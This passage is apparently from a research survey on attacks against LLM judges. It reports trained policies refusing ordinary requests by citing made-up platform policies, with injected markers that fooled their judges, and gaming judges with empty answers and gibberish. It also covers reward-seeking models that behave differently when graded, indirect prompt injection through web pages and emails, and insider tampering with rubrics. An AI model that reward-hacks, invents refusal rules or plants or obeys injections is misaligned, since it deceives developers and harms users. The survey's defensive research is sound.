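*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) separates this threat from outsider attacks by assuming that a policy can write only its response and that it produces only text that is fairly natural for a language model. The second assumption is more useful. The first distinguishes the two threats less than the paper suggests, because a student or a benchmark entrant also writes only the response.

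They measure naturalness by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict. A string of $m$ tokens with perplexity $P$ has probability $P^{-m}$. A four-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a policy that writes 8,000 answers in training has a fair chance of producing it. Gradient-based attacks often have perplexities of a million or more. At a perplexity of a million, a four-token string has a probability of $10^{-24}$, so a policy would practically never write it by chance, although a human attacker could paste it in.

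AdvJudge-Zero searches for natural strings by asking the judge model itself what text is likely to appear where the answer goes. It extends the most probable continuations up to seven tokens and inserts each into the full evaluation prompt. It then calculates

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

where the two terms are the judge's internal scores for the words "No" and "Yes". If $F$ falls below zero, the string has turned a rejection into an acceptance.

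Li, Wu and Liu tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 judge-and-set combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that the judge accepted in place of an answer. That figure is an upper bound because a pool could contain hundreds of strings. The median string worked on 30.3% of questions. Strings added to the end of a wrong solution were less effective, changing 58.1% of verdicts from Omni-Judge, which is specialised for mathematics, and at most 23% from the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges.

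Actual training produced an even simpler exploit, the empty answer. Li, Wu and Liu trained a small Qwen policy on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In 5 of 10 runs, the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the 8,000 answers, which the researchers count as a collapse. Across these runs and ten more on school arithmetic, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. A few hundred others imitated chat formatting, as many of the strings from the search did. The experiment supports the idea that policies find natural-looking exploits, but the search predicted poorly which one they would use most.

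The text a policy naturally produces also changes as it learns. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that a policy trained on mathematics learned to write long stretches of gibberish that its judge accepted. An untrained model would rarely write such text, but a policy can learn to do so in small steps if the judge rewards each one.

### Policies that learned to write injections

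*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring resist these tricks on general requests, which have no single correct answer. The study used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. It trained smaller Qwen3 judges on examples graded by gpt-oss-120b, and these judges scored the policies' answers from 0 to 9 during the policies' training. The study then used gpt-oss-120b to grade the trained policies.

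Judges that gave a score immediately led to ordinary reward hacking. Their scores rose towards 9, while scores from the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With judges that reasoned first, the gold-standard score also kept rising, sharply so after 700 to 1,000 steps.

A model based on Llama-3.1-8B seemed successful until researchers read its answers and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It wrote that a platform policy forbade the task, then added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, an assessment praising the refusal, and a made-up policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

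No human wrote this prompt injection, but it closely resembles the constant answer that Zheng and colleagues designed by hand, which also made the candidate's text appear to have ended. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already contained rules against such text, because the team had seen similar outputs in earlier tests. Those rules failed, as did several further changes to the prompt aimed at this specific strategy.

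The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, higher than the 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Policies based on two other models scored much lower. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy with a judge that compared pairs of answers, it scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. It had learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. A developer who had never written an attack or read the answers could report such a score in good faith.

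### Models that reason about their grader

None of these exploits requires the policy to understand that a judge exists, but some models do reason about their grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and returned 4.

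The researchers call this reward-seeking, which they define as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. A model may do this without mentioning it, so they measured it by changing the belief. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style $f$ and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

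$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ and $D$ show what the grader and the other authority prefer, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The gap tended to grow during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 without safety training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise varied with what it thought the grader rewarded.

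Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A policy that writes empty answers may have learned only a habit, which stops scoring well when the developer replaces the judge. A reward-seeking model might instead work out what the new judge scores highly. It could also behave perfectly whenever it expects to be graded, which would make a good evaluation result less informative.

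### Why the usual deterrents fail

Sanctions cannot deter a policy, so the closest substitute is a negative reward whenever a detector finds an exploit. This changes behaviour, but it also rewards exploits that the detector misses. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards without changing its underlying preferences.

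Keeping the evaluation prompt secret doesn't help, because the policy learns from rewards and doesn't need to read the prompt. The policy also gets far more attempts than a student or an author. The small runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* submitted 8,000 answers to the judge, so even a weakness that only one answer in a thousand would expose is a serious problem.

The developer also has advantages that an exam board or a benchmark organiser lacks. They can read every answer, stop the run, return to an earlier version of the policy and replace the judge. They can prioritise defences against the exploits that their own policy is likely to produce.

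### Auditing the judge before training

Counting how many known exploits a judge accepts can be a misleading test of whether a policy will learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues found that one small judge accepted many known exploit strings, yet no policy exploited it in training. A more accurate judge, made by training the first one further, was exploited.

In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offered an explanation. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get the exploit's exposure:

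$$r_{j,f} = \hat{p}_f \times \text{FPR}_{j,f}$$

Here $\hat{p}_f$ is the share of the untrained policy's answers that use exploit $f$, and $\text{FPR}_{j,f}$ is the share of problems on which judge $j$ accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, $256\,r_{j,f}$ is the expected number of times the exploit earns a reward per step.

The researchers tested 14 known kinds of exploit in 36 runs, using seven judges and a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs. The exploit that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of exploits for which exposure and either acceptance rate or frequency predicted different winners, and the exploit with the higher exposure won every time. In two of those runs, an exploit that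 the judge accepted 61% of the time beat one that it accepted 90% of the time, because the policy wrote it more often.

Difficulty mattered, as it does in the worked example. All 12 cases occurred on problems that the policy could rarely solve. The number of rewards an exploit needed before it took hold was also roughly predictable, at between 234 and 804, so Lyu and colleagues could estimate when exploitation would begin as well as which exploit would come first.

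The audit needs only about 5% as many answers as a training run to measure how often the policy writes each exploit. It also catches weaknesses in recent judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a single symbol as the answer to 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the other exploits. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 exploits on at most 1.5% of problems.

However, the audit covers only exploits that someone has thought of. It also predicts only the first exploit to take hold, and in several runs that exploit was later replaced by one the judge accepted more often. Fixing one weakness may delay exploitation only briefly. When the researchers made the judge reject the leading exploit in two of the runs, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. A developer should therefore fix every exploit with high exposure before training, not just the top one.

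The experiment was also artificial because the researchers had to add exploits to the original policy's earlier training data. Without that change, the policy used any of the 14 exploits in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for them to spread within the 300 steps of a run. The results show that exposure can rank known exploits, but they don't show how often ordinary policies reach dangerous levels. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same process by giving judges known biases and observing how those biases trigger reward hacking.

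### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

A developer can also train the judge to reject known exploits. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 ordinary graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled wrong. It accepted master keys only 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its agreement with human graders stayed high. The test strings did not appear in the training data, so the judge had not just memorised them. A judge trained only on the ordinary answers averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%, so much of the improvement came from those answers.

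New strings from the *AdvJudge-Zero* search still fooled that retrained judge on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the set. Li, Wu and Liu then retrained judges themselves on the strings they had found, and the mix of strings mattered more than the number. After retraining on 265 strings sampled without balancing the kinds, Omni-Judge still accepted strings from other model families on 32% of questions, slightly more than before retraining. Giving equal weight to nine kinds of string reduced this to 10%. In another test, ten varied strings reduced the rate to 4%, but a set of 50 dominated by two kinds raised it to nearly 100%.

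The method also worked in training. With a retrained Qwen3-30B judge, none of the ten runs on harder mathematics collapsed, compared with five before, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. On school arithmetic, collapsed runs fell from three to zero. The retrained judge also rejected nearly all the empty answers. However, the main comparison used a very small policy, and a stronger one might find exploits that this one could not.

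Training a judge only to be more accurate can make it easier to exploit. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the judge that was exploited recognised correct answers better than its predecessor, but it accepted false claims of authority 35% of the time, up from 21.7%. Around training step 450, the reward from that judge rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers did not.

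A judge that resists one set of strings isn't necessarily safe to use in training either. The *AdvJudge-Zero* strings fooled General-Verifier, a judge made for checking answers, on fewer than 4% of questions. Yet all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed, because it filled in the missing answers in unfinished solutions and then approved those solutions.

### Judges kept out of training

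A held-out judge grades the policy from time to time but never supplies the reward. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on medical and science questions. During training, GPT-4o mini scored every answer against a rubric, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on separate questions. On the medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. On the science questions, the score from Claude fell by 22 points from its peak. A judge that is always too strict or too lenient could not explain these declines, because a constant bias shifts the whole curve without reversing its direction.

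Claude cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so a developer might use it only for occasional checks. Yang and colleagues also tried a cheaper measure that needs no second judge in training. They removed a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. For their largest model, this raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on the science questions. But ordinary training had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it at the right moment would have gained more than continuing with the random rubric.

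A developer can also check which points the two judges disagree on. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three held-out judges from different companies. At each check, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three held-out judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors included accepting answers that met only half of a requirement or were merely on the right topic.

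They also found a warning sign that requires no other judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. A small difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric suggests that the policy has learned what the rubric requires. In each of their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the held-out judges' score. When the training judge was weak, its own score never gave a useful signal to stop.

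A held-out judge cannot detect a flaw it shares with the training judge. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalised errors or padding. After the policy was trained with the stronger judge, the three held-out judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%, because the trained policy's answers were longer, less relevant and less accurate. A developer therefore needs some held-out grading that does not use the training rubric.

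The refusals that Liu and colleagues found are a harder case, because gpt-oss-120b was effectively a held-out judge and its score rose along with the training judge's. The training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When the researchers trained judges without it, the scores diverged again, which revealed the exploitation. A held-out judge should therefore have as little connection to the training judge as possible. But GPT-4.1 had no such connection and also gave the refusals high scores, so developers still need people to read samples of the answers.

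### Answers that a program can check

When a question has a definite answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it, and persuasive phrases have no effect. Huang and colleagues tested three such programs on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only 86% of correct answers, because the same result can be written in many ways. They missed more correct answers from stronger models, and on general science questions they recognised fewer than 60% of correct answers. A policy trained with such a program has little to gain from exploits, but it loses rewards for some correct answers.

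To recover the missing answers, Huang and colleagues had an LLM judge review whatever the program rejected. This raised average performance on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and added about a quarter to the training time. It does not make the system safer, because an exploit that the program rejects still goes to the judge, and the judge that was exploited was used in this same arrangement.

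The choice of judge for that second stage therefore matters. xVerify, a family of small judges, is trained only to decide whether two answers match, and gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. With an xVerify judge in the second stage, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. No policy exploited xVerify in the runs by Lyu and colleagues either. But xVerify needs a reference answer, so it cannot grade an essay or a piece of medical advice.

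## Third parties whose content reaches the evaluator through someone else's work

An honest candidate can unknowingly pass an attack to the evaluator in a web page, email or tool result that it quotes or that appears in its trace. The attacker who wrote that text did not enter the evaluation, and the organiser may not know who they are.

*AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of recorded attacks on agents, defines this attacker as someone who writes the content of one of the agent's observations but cannot change the user's instruction, the agent's parameters or the tools.

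The owner of the museum's website usually knows less than the other attackers. They can't tell which question the agent is answering, which model will judge it, or whether any judge will read the page. But planting a passage takes almost no effort, and it reaches every agent that visits.

### Three ways the museum's page can change a result

Suppose a museum opened in 1974, and the owner adds to its page a passage addressed to language models. Once an agent opens the page, the result depends on which model follows the passage.

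| Who follows the passage | Agent's answer | Judge's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only | Wrong year | Fail | The verdict is correct, but the page caused the failure |
| The judge only | 1974 | Fail | An honest agent loses a point for a correct answer |
| Both | Wrong year | Pass | The benchmark counts a hijacked agent as successful |

The owner can address one sentence to the agent and another to the grader. The agent may ignore the second sentence because it is irrelevant to the task, so an agent that resists injection doesn't protect the grader.

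An organiser who suspects an attack can tell these cases apart with two reruns. The first deletes the passage from the saved trace, keeps the agent's actions and own words unchanged, and grades the trace again. If the verdict changes, the passage probably influenced the judge. The second runs the agent on a clean copy of the page to see whether its answer changes. Both need several repetitions because a model can give different results on the same input. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini repeated its own verdict on only 90.2% of 388 traces.

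### Promotion, sabotage and concealment

Some third parties want to sell something. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* tested sellers who could write only text about their own product. They used that text to instruct the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it with the information the agent had about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The sellers didn't need to know anything about the user, because the agent supplied those details. With GPT-5 as the agent, the share of simulated users who chose the product rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments.

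The attack left the facts about every product unchanged, and in a third of the tasks the promoted product was worse than its rivals on quality and cost. A judge that only checks facts could therefore find nothing wrong, and might even score the response higher for its personal touch. To catch the attack, it would need to compare the recommended product with its rivals. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses two judges for a similar problem. One knows the attacker's aim and the correct answer, and scores how far the agent has moved from the answer towards the aim. The other sees only the question and the agent's output, and scores how trustworthy it seems.

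Injected content can sabotage an agent's work without taking control of the agent. Nguyen and colleagues planted instructions in files, terminal output and other material that agents read while doing 40 computer tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted on them in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of users' tasks that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, as scored by an LLM judge. GPT-5 acted on them more often, in 26.3% of runs, but still completed 94.3% of the users' tasks, so a judge that scored only the user's task would have missed the problem.

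When programs checked Claude Haiku 4.5's work instead of an LLM judge, its completion rate fell less, from 52.5% to 43.3%. Attack text in the trace may have made the LLM judge harsher. But this is weak evidence that the judge was hijacked, because the programs already applied a stricter standard and each attack ran only on tasks that suited it.

An attacker may also want the attack to go unnoticed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one such scenario, attackers had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

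The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also met the conditions on its reply. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so ordinary attackers would probably do worse. Still, a safety benchmark that judged only final replies would miss the best-concealed attacks and make a vulnerable agent look safe.

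### How benchmarks judge traces full of attack text

Benchmarks that measure attacks on agents have to judge traces that contain hostile text. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran 169 attacks on OpenClaw, an agent with access to real test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model behind the agent. The judge, GPT-5.3, read the whole trace and was instructed not to count an attack as successful just because the attack text appeared there.

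| Benchmark | What the LLM judge reads | Checks by other means | Evidence about the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LivePI | The whole trace, plus records of side effects where available | Inspection of sent email, security settings, transactions and logs | The researchers acknowledge possible bias and error, and call for fuller human evaluation |
| INFUSE | The whole trace | Programs that look for effects such as stolen files or changed credentials | Two other judges on 2,996 traces, and human labels on 219 |
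| The 2026 competition | The agent's final turn, and the conversation without the attacker's text | A program that compares the agent's actions with the harmful one | The pass mark came from experience with earlier competitions, not from tuning on these data |

In INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini judged the full set of traces but missed 24 of the 60 attacks that human labellers considered successful. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.92. The researchers had deliberately included many traces on which the judges disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini alone probably does better on typical traces.

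*VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of attacks that agents see on screen, also compared its judges with human labels. On 100 traces, the judges' majority vote matched the human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and 95% of the time on whether it had completed it.

These results show that judges can usually read about an attack without falling for it, but the attackers were trying to steer the agent, so we can't tell how judges respond to text written for them. Researchers have measured the hijacking of agents far more than the hijacking of judges that read traces. The closest direct test is *Gaming the Judge*, which raised judges' false-pass rates by rewriting the agent's reasoning. However, the candidate controls that reasoning, and the test left the observations unchanged.

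None of these studies ran the reverse experiment, which would keep the agent's reasoning, actions and answer fixed, add text aimed at the judge to one observation, and compare verdicts. Any estimate of the risk is therefore an inference from two better-studied cases, attacks on judges through submissions and attacks on agents through observations.

### Labelling each passage by its origin

Many judge prompts do little to separate the agent's words from other people's. The prompt for computer tasks in *AJ-Bench* (2026) inserts the entire trace under one heading. In their BenchJack audit, Wang and colleagues found that WebArena's judge prompt did not mark inserted text. If an honest agent had quoted a hostile sentence, the sentence would have appeared next to the grading instructions.

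To label text reliably, the software that runs the agent has to record the source of each observation when it arrives. It should take the source from the tool call and ignore any claims about the source in the text itself. It then removes any imitation markers from the observation and encloses it in real ones that name the source. It also searches the agent's answer for passages that match a stored observation and labels them as quotations. The judge's instructions state that labelled text is evidence and never a command. The search won't find a hostile instruction that the agent has paraphrased.

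In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on agents, labels naming the type of source cut the average attack success rate by 32.5 percentage points, from 58.2% to about 26%, on a set of attacks chosen because they often worked. The labels also reduced task completion, by 3.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 18.3 with Gemma-3-12B. The study reports no comparable figures for judges, but the attacks that still succeeded suggest that labels may not fully protect them either. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role tags suggest that a model may treat text according to its style, whatever its label.

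Labelling content with the wrong source can be worse than giving it no label. All 15 group-chat attacks in LivePI succeeded against all five models, even when the sender was a stranger to the agent's owner. Zhao and colleagues traced much of the problem to the software, which gave messages from any group member the same "user" label as the owner's, although it labelled tool results separately. A similar error occurs when a judge prompt presents a quotation as the agent's own statement.

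Researchers can mark the exact hostile passage because they planted it. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.6 judges each trace with that passage marked. An organiser doesn't know which sentences are hostile and can only mark whole pages as the work of outsiders.

### Showing the judge less of the third party's text

The most direct defence is to withhold the attacker's text from the evaluator. In the 2026 competition, the LLM judge received the conversation without the attacker's passage and scored only the agent's final turn, excluding its reasoning. The attacker's words can still reach the judge if a hijacked agent repeats them in its reply.

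Withholding the source is a problem when the judge needs it to check the answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of an assistant that read three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give a cost. One of them gave a range per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only the answer, but it flagged the error when it also had the passages.

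On a larger set of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing the best of the three judges didn't make up for the missing source. In the museum example, a judge without the page can't tell whether the agent's quotation is accurate.

A judge without the trace can also seem to detect more faults than it does. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, added faults to correct runs of a customer-support agent and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't have detected them, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of those runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the clean originals. This reduced the judge's detection rate for faults that didn't affect the outcome from 45% to 4.8 percentage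 points.

This problem can also go unnoticed in security tests. In their survey of injection attacks, Wang and colleagues found that many defences for agents look effective because they suppress outside content, but fail on tasks that depend on it. Similarly, a judge that does not read web pages would do well on a test that counted only successful injections.

A compromise is to give the judge only the parts of a source it needs. Kumar and colleagues found that with the most relevant 11% of a source, a judge could still find 98% of the errors it could find with the whole source. Burying the source among ten irrelevant documents, by contrast, reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points. However, they didn't test against attackers, and a website owner can put a hostile sentence right next to the fact the judge needs.

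The form of the extract therefore matters more for security than its length. Suppose one model reads the museum's page and may return only a four-digit year, and a program rejects anything else. A hijacked extractor could still return the wrong year, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the judge. If it could write a free summary, it could include the instruction there. But the strict format loses context. If the page says the museum opened to members in 1974 and to the public in 1976, the judge can't work out from a single year which date the agent should have given.

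For a direct quotation, the judge may not need the page, because the program that checks the quotation against the page can report only whether they match. This doesn't work for a paraphrase, but a small entailment model, which only decides whether a statement follows from a text, might help. Such a model writes no text and so has no instructions to follow, although an attacker could still look for wording that makes it answer wrongly. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, an entailment model combined with a map from claims to evidence found 92.7% of errors in text based on a source, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did barely better than chance on summaries, which reword their sources heavily.

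Inspecting a task's result directly, where there is one, also protects against third parties. Text on a web page saying that an email was never sent can't alter the record in the outbox. But such checks are incomplete. In INFUSE, the programs that checked for an attack's effect disagreed with the LLM judge on 10.8% of 41,824 traces. In about three quarters of these cases, only the judge reported a successful attack, often because the agent had started to comply without producing the effect the program looked for. In the rest, only the program reported one, often because a normal command resembled the attack.

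### Evidence lost before it reaches the judge

Labelling, removing and extracting text all add software between the trace and the judge, and that software can lose evidence even without an attack. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which judges had to say whether a marked step in an agent's run was a mistake. A program converted each saved run into a text file for the judge. It copied the agent's messages but not its tool calls, which the trace stored in a separate field. Agents often act without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges assessed were blank.

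The files still matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints), because a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. The judges' answers didn't reveal the fault either. When the file ended at the marked step, Claude Opus 5 abstained at least once on every blank step, but GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps where the agent had made a mistake and 22 of the 27 where it had acted correctly.

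The missing calls also distorted the main result. The pipeline was measuring how much more often a judge flags mistakes when it can see the rest of the run:

$$G = (F_E - P_E) - (F_C - P_C)$$

Here $F$ is the number of flags with the full run, $P$ is the number with only the run up to the marked step, and $E$ and $C$ denote mistaken and correct steps. For Claude Opus 5, the result was $(17-2)-(2-0) = 13$ with the original files and $(22-20)-(2-2) = 2$ after the researchers restored the missing tool calls. Most of the apparent benefit of later context was therefore due to the absence of those calls from the original files.

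Xia and colleagues set four requirements for such software. The necessary content must survive conversion, each check must cover what it is supposed to cover, a failed check must stop the process, and the judge must read exactly the file that passed. They suggest a test for each. To test the first, a developer converts a step whose only content is a tool call and confirms that the call appears in the judge's file.

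Two of the faults they found would matter in an attack. Both of the pipeline's checking programs confirmed that every tool call had a result, but not that every result had a call, so a forged record of a page the agent never opened could have passed. In another test, a file that changed after its last check still reached the program standing in for the judge. Three added controls stopped 18 of 19 deliberate faults, and the one they missed was an old script that never ran. The researchers designed those faults knowing the code of this one pipeline, so the controls may catch fewer elsewhere.

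Even the repaired files omitted the name of the tool behind each result, so the judge couldn't have seen where a passage came from. An organiser who relies on origin labels should put a known passage into a test trace and check that it reaches the judge with the right label. They should also keep a copy of each page as the agent saw it, since the page's owner can change it before anyone checks a quotation.

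### Penalties that an outsider can trigger

Penalties can deter named authors because they are penalised for hidden text they wrote themselves. With third-party text, the writer is someone other than the candidate. If any injection in the trace disqualifies the candidate, a competitor can remove a rival by planting one where the rival's agent will find it, even if the injection fools nobody.

The risk grows quickly with the number of tasks. If the planted passage turns up in a share $v$ of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ tasks is

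$$1 - (1 - v)^N$$

With invented values of 0.5% for $v$ and 500 for $N$, this is about 92%. The attacker can have their own agent avoid the page, or serve the passage only to visitors that look like the rival's agent.

A rule that disqualifies candidates whenever an injection is present also punishes those who behave well. According to *DriftNet* (2026), a study of injection detectors, the 12,536 traces in the AgentDrift collection include separate categories for agents that saw an injection and resisted it, and for harmless content that resembles an attack, such as a genuine security warning. The rule would disqualify the agents that resisted, and if the detector mistook harmless content for an attack, it would disqualify the agents that saw that content too.

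Human authors face the same problem when they quote others. LivePI's appendix prints shortened examples of its attacks, with a note that they are not instructions to reviewers or review software. An automatic rule could penalise the paper for printing these examples. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes to detect injection attempts in grant applications and make the result part of the evaluation. This is reasonable when the applicant wrote every word, but an application may also contain a partner's letter or a quotation from another report.

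If the organiser ignored all third-party text, a dishonest developer could put an attack on a website, train an agent to quote it and blame the site's owner. The organiser therefore needs to find out where the text came from before punishing anyone. *AgentTracer* (2026) presents a method for locating the source of an injection after an attack and reconstructing the events that followed. It checks the agent's written reasoning against the tool calls that ran, because the reasoning may not be truthful. However, correctly tracing an injection to a website doesn't show who controls the site.

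The organiser doesn't need to settle that question to correct the score. They can rerun the affected task on a clean copy of the page and use the new result. Then neither a rival who plants an injection nor a dishonest developer who quotes one gains anything. Dropping the task for everyone would be less work, but it would let an outsider choose which tasks count. If the benchmark is meant to measure resistance to injection, the organiser should plant the attacks and give every candidate the same ones.

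## Attackers who can change the evaluator's rubric, prompt or weights

All the attackers described so far write part of the material being judged. An attacker inside the evaluation pipeline or its supply chain instead changes the model's weights or what Al Masoud and colleagues call the evaluation context, which is mainly the rubric and other instructions. This attacker could be an employee who maintains the marking prompt, a volunteer who contributes to a shared rubric, a supplier of training data, or someone who uploads a ready-made judge for others to download.

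An attacker who can change the evaluator's rubric, prompt or weights can affect every submission with a single change. If an evaluator grades 10,000 essays, an employee who edits its prompt can alter every grade, whereas a student who hides an instruction in one essay can alter one. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) makes the same point about language models in general. An injection in a user's message compromises the reply to that message, but a poisoned system prompt can affect every later conversation because it holds the operator's standing instructions.

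An insider who can change the reference answer, as in the museum example, doesn't even need to mislead the judge.

### The same attacks in the submission and in the prompt

In April 2025, Maloyan and Namiot compared attacks by a submission's author with attacks through the judge's instructions. They used five judges: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.2 3B. The four tasks covered human preferences, search answers, chat questions and code review.

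They also used four types of attack. Basic injection is a plain command to give a certain score. Complex word bombardment puts a string of rare words before the command, and contextual misdirection puts relevant text and a sudden change of format before it. Adaptive search uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly vary the most successful attacks. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Attack | In the submission | In the judge's prompt | Difference in points |
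|---|---|---|---|
| Basic injection | 42.3% | 58.7% | 16.4 |
| Complex word bombardment | 35.7% | 47.2% | 11.5 |
| Contextual misdirection | 48.6% | 62.4% | 13.8 |
| Adaptive search | 53.2% | 68.5% | 15.3 |

Maloyan and Namiot's text puts the difference at 15 to 17 points, but their own table gives 11.5 to 16.4.

These figures probably understate what an insider can do. The attacks on the prompt tried to override the evaluation criteria, whereas someone with permission to edit the prompt can delete them. The models are also old. Newer ones mostly ignore simple injections in essays, but this offers little reassurance about insiders, because a model that follows its operator's instructions more faithfully may also do so when the prompt has been tampered with.

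The two threat models leave out several attackers. The owner of the museum's website neither submits work nor edits the prompt. A model in training writes submissions, but it learns from thousands of verdicts, which an ordinary author cannot do.

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), instead sorts attacks on judges by mechanism. Instruction attacks give the judge a direct command, while content attacks shift the verdict by manipulating the content and context of the evaluation. Filters that look for the wording of commands can counter instruction attacks, and a panel of models can reveal content attacks through inconsistent verdicts.

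The boundary between the two classes is blurred, because the thesis classes word bombardment and contextual misdirection as content attacks although both include a command. Neither class fits an edited rubric well, because the judge is supposed to follow its rubric, so the attacker needs no hidden command and leaves the submission unchanged. Knowing how an attack works can help an organiser choose a filter, but the attacker's access determines whether the attack passes through that filter.

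### Rubric edits that pass the benchmark

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can edit only the rubric. Organisations often test a new rubric on a benchmark of answers that people have already compared, then use it on other material, called the target domain. The attacker wants a rubric that passes the benchmark test but gives worse verdicts in the target domain.

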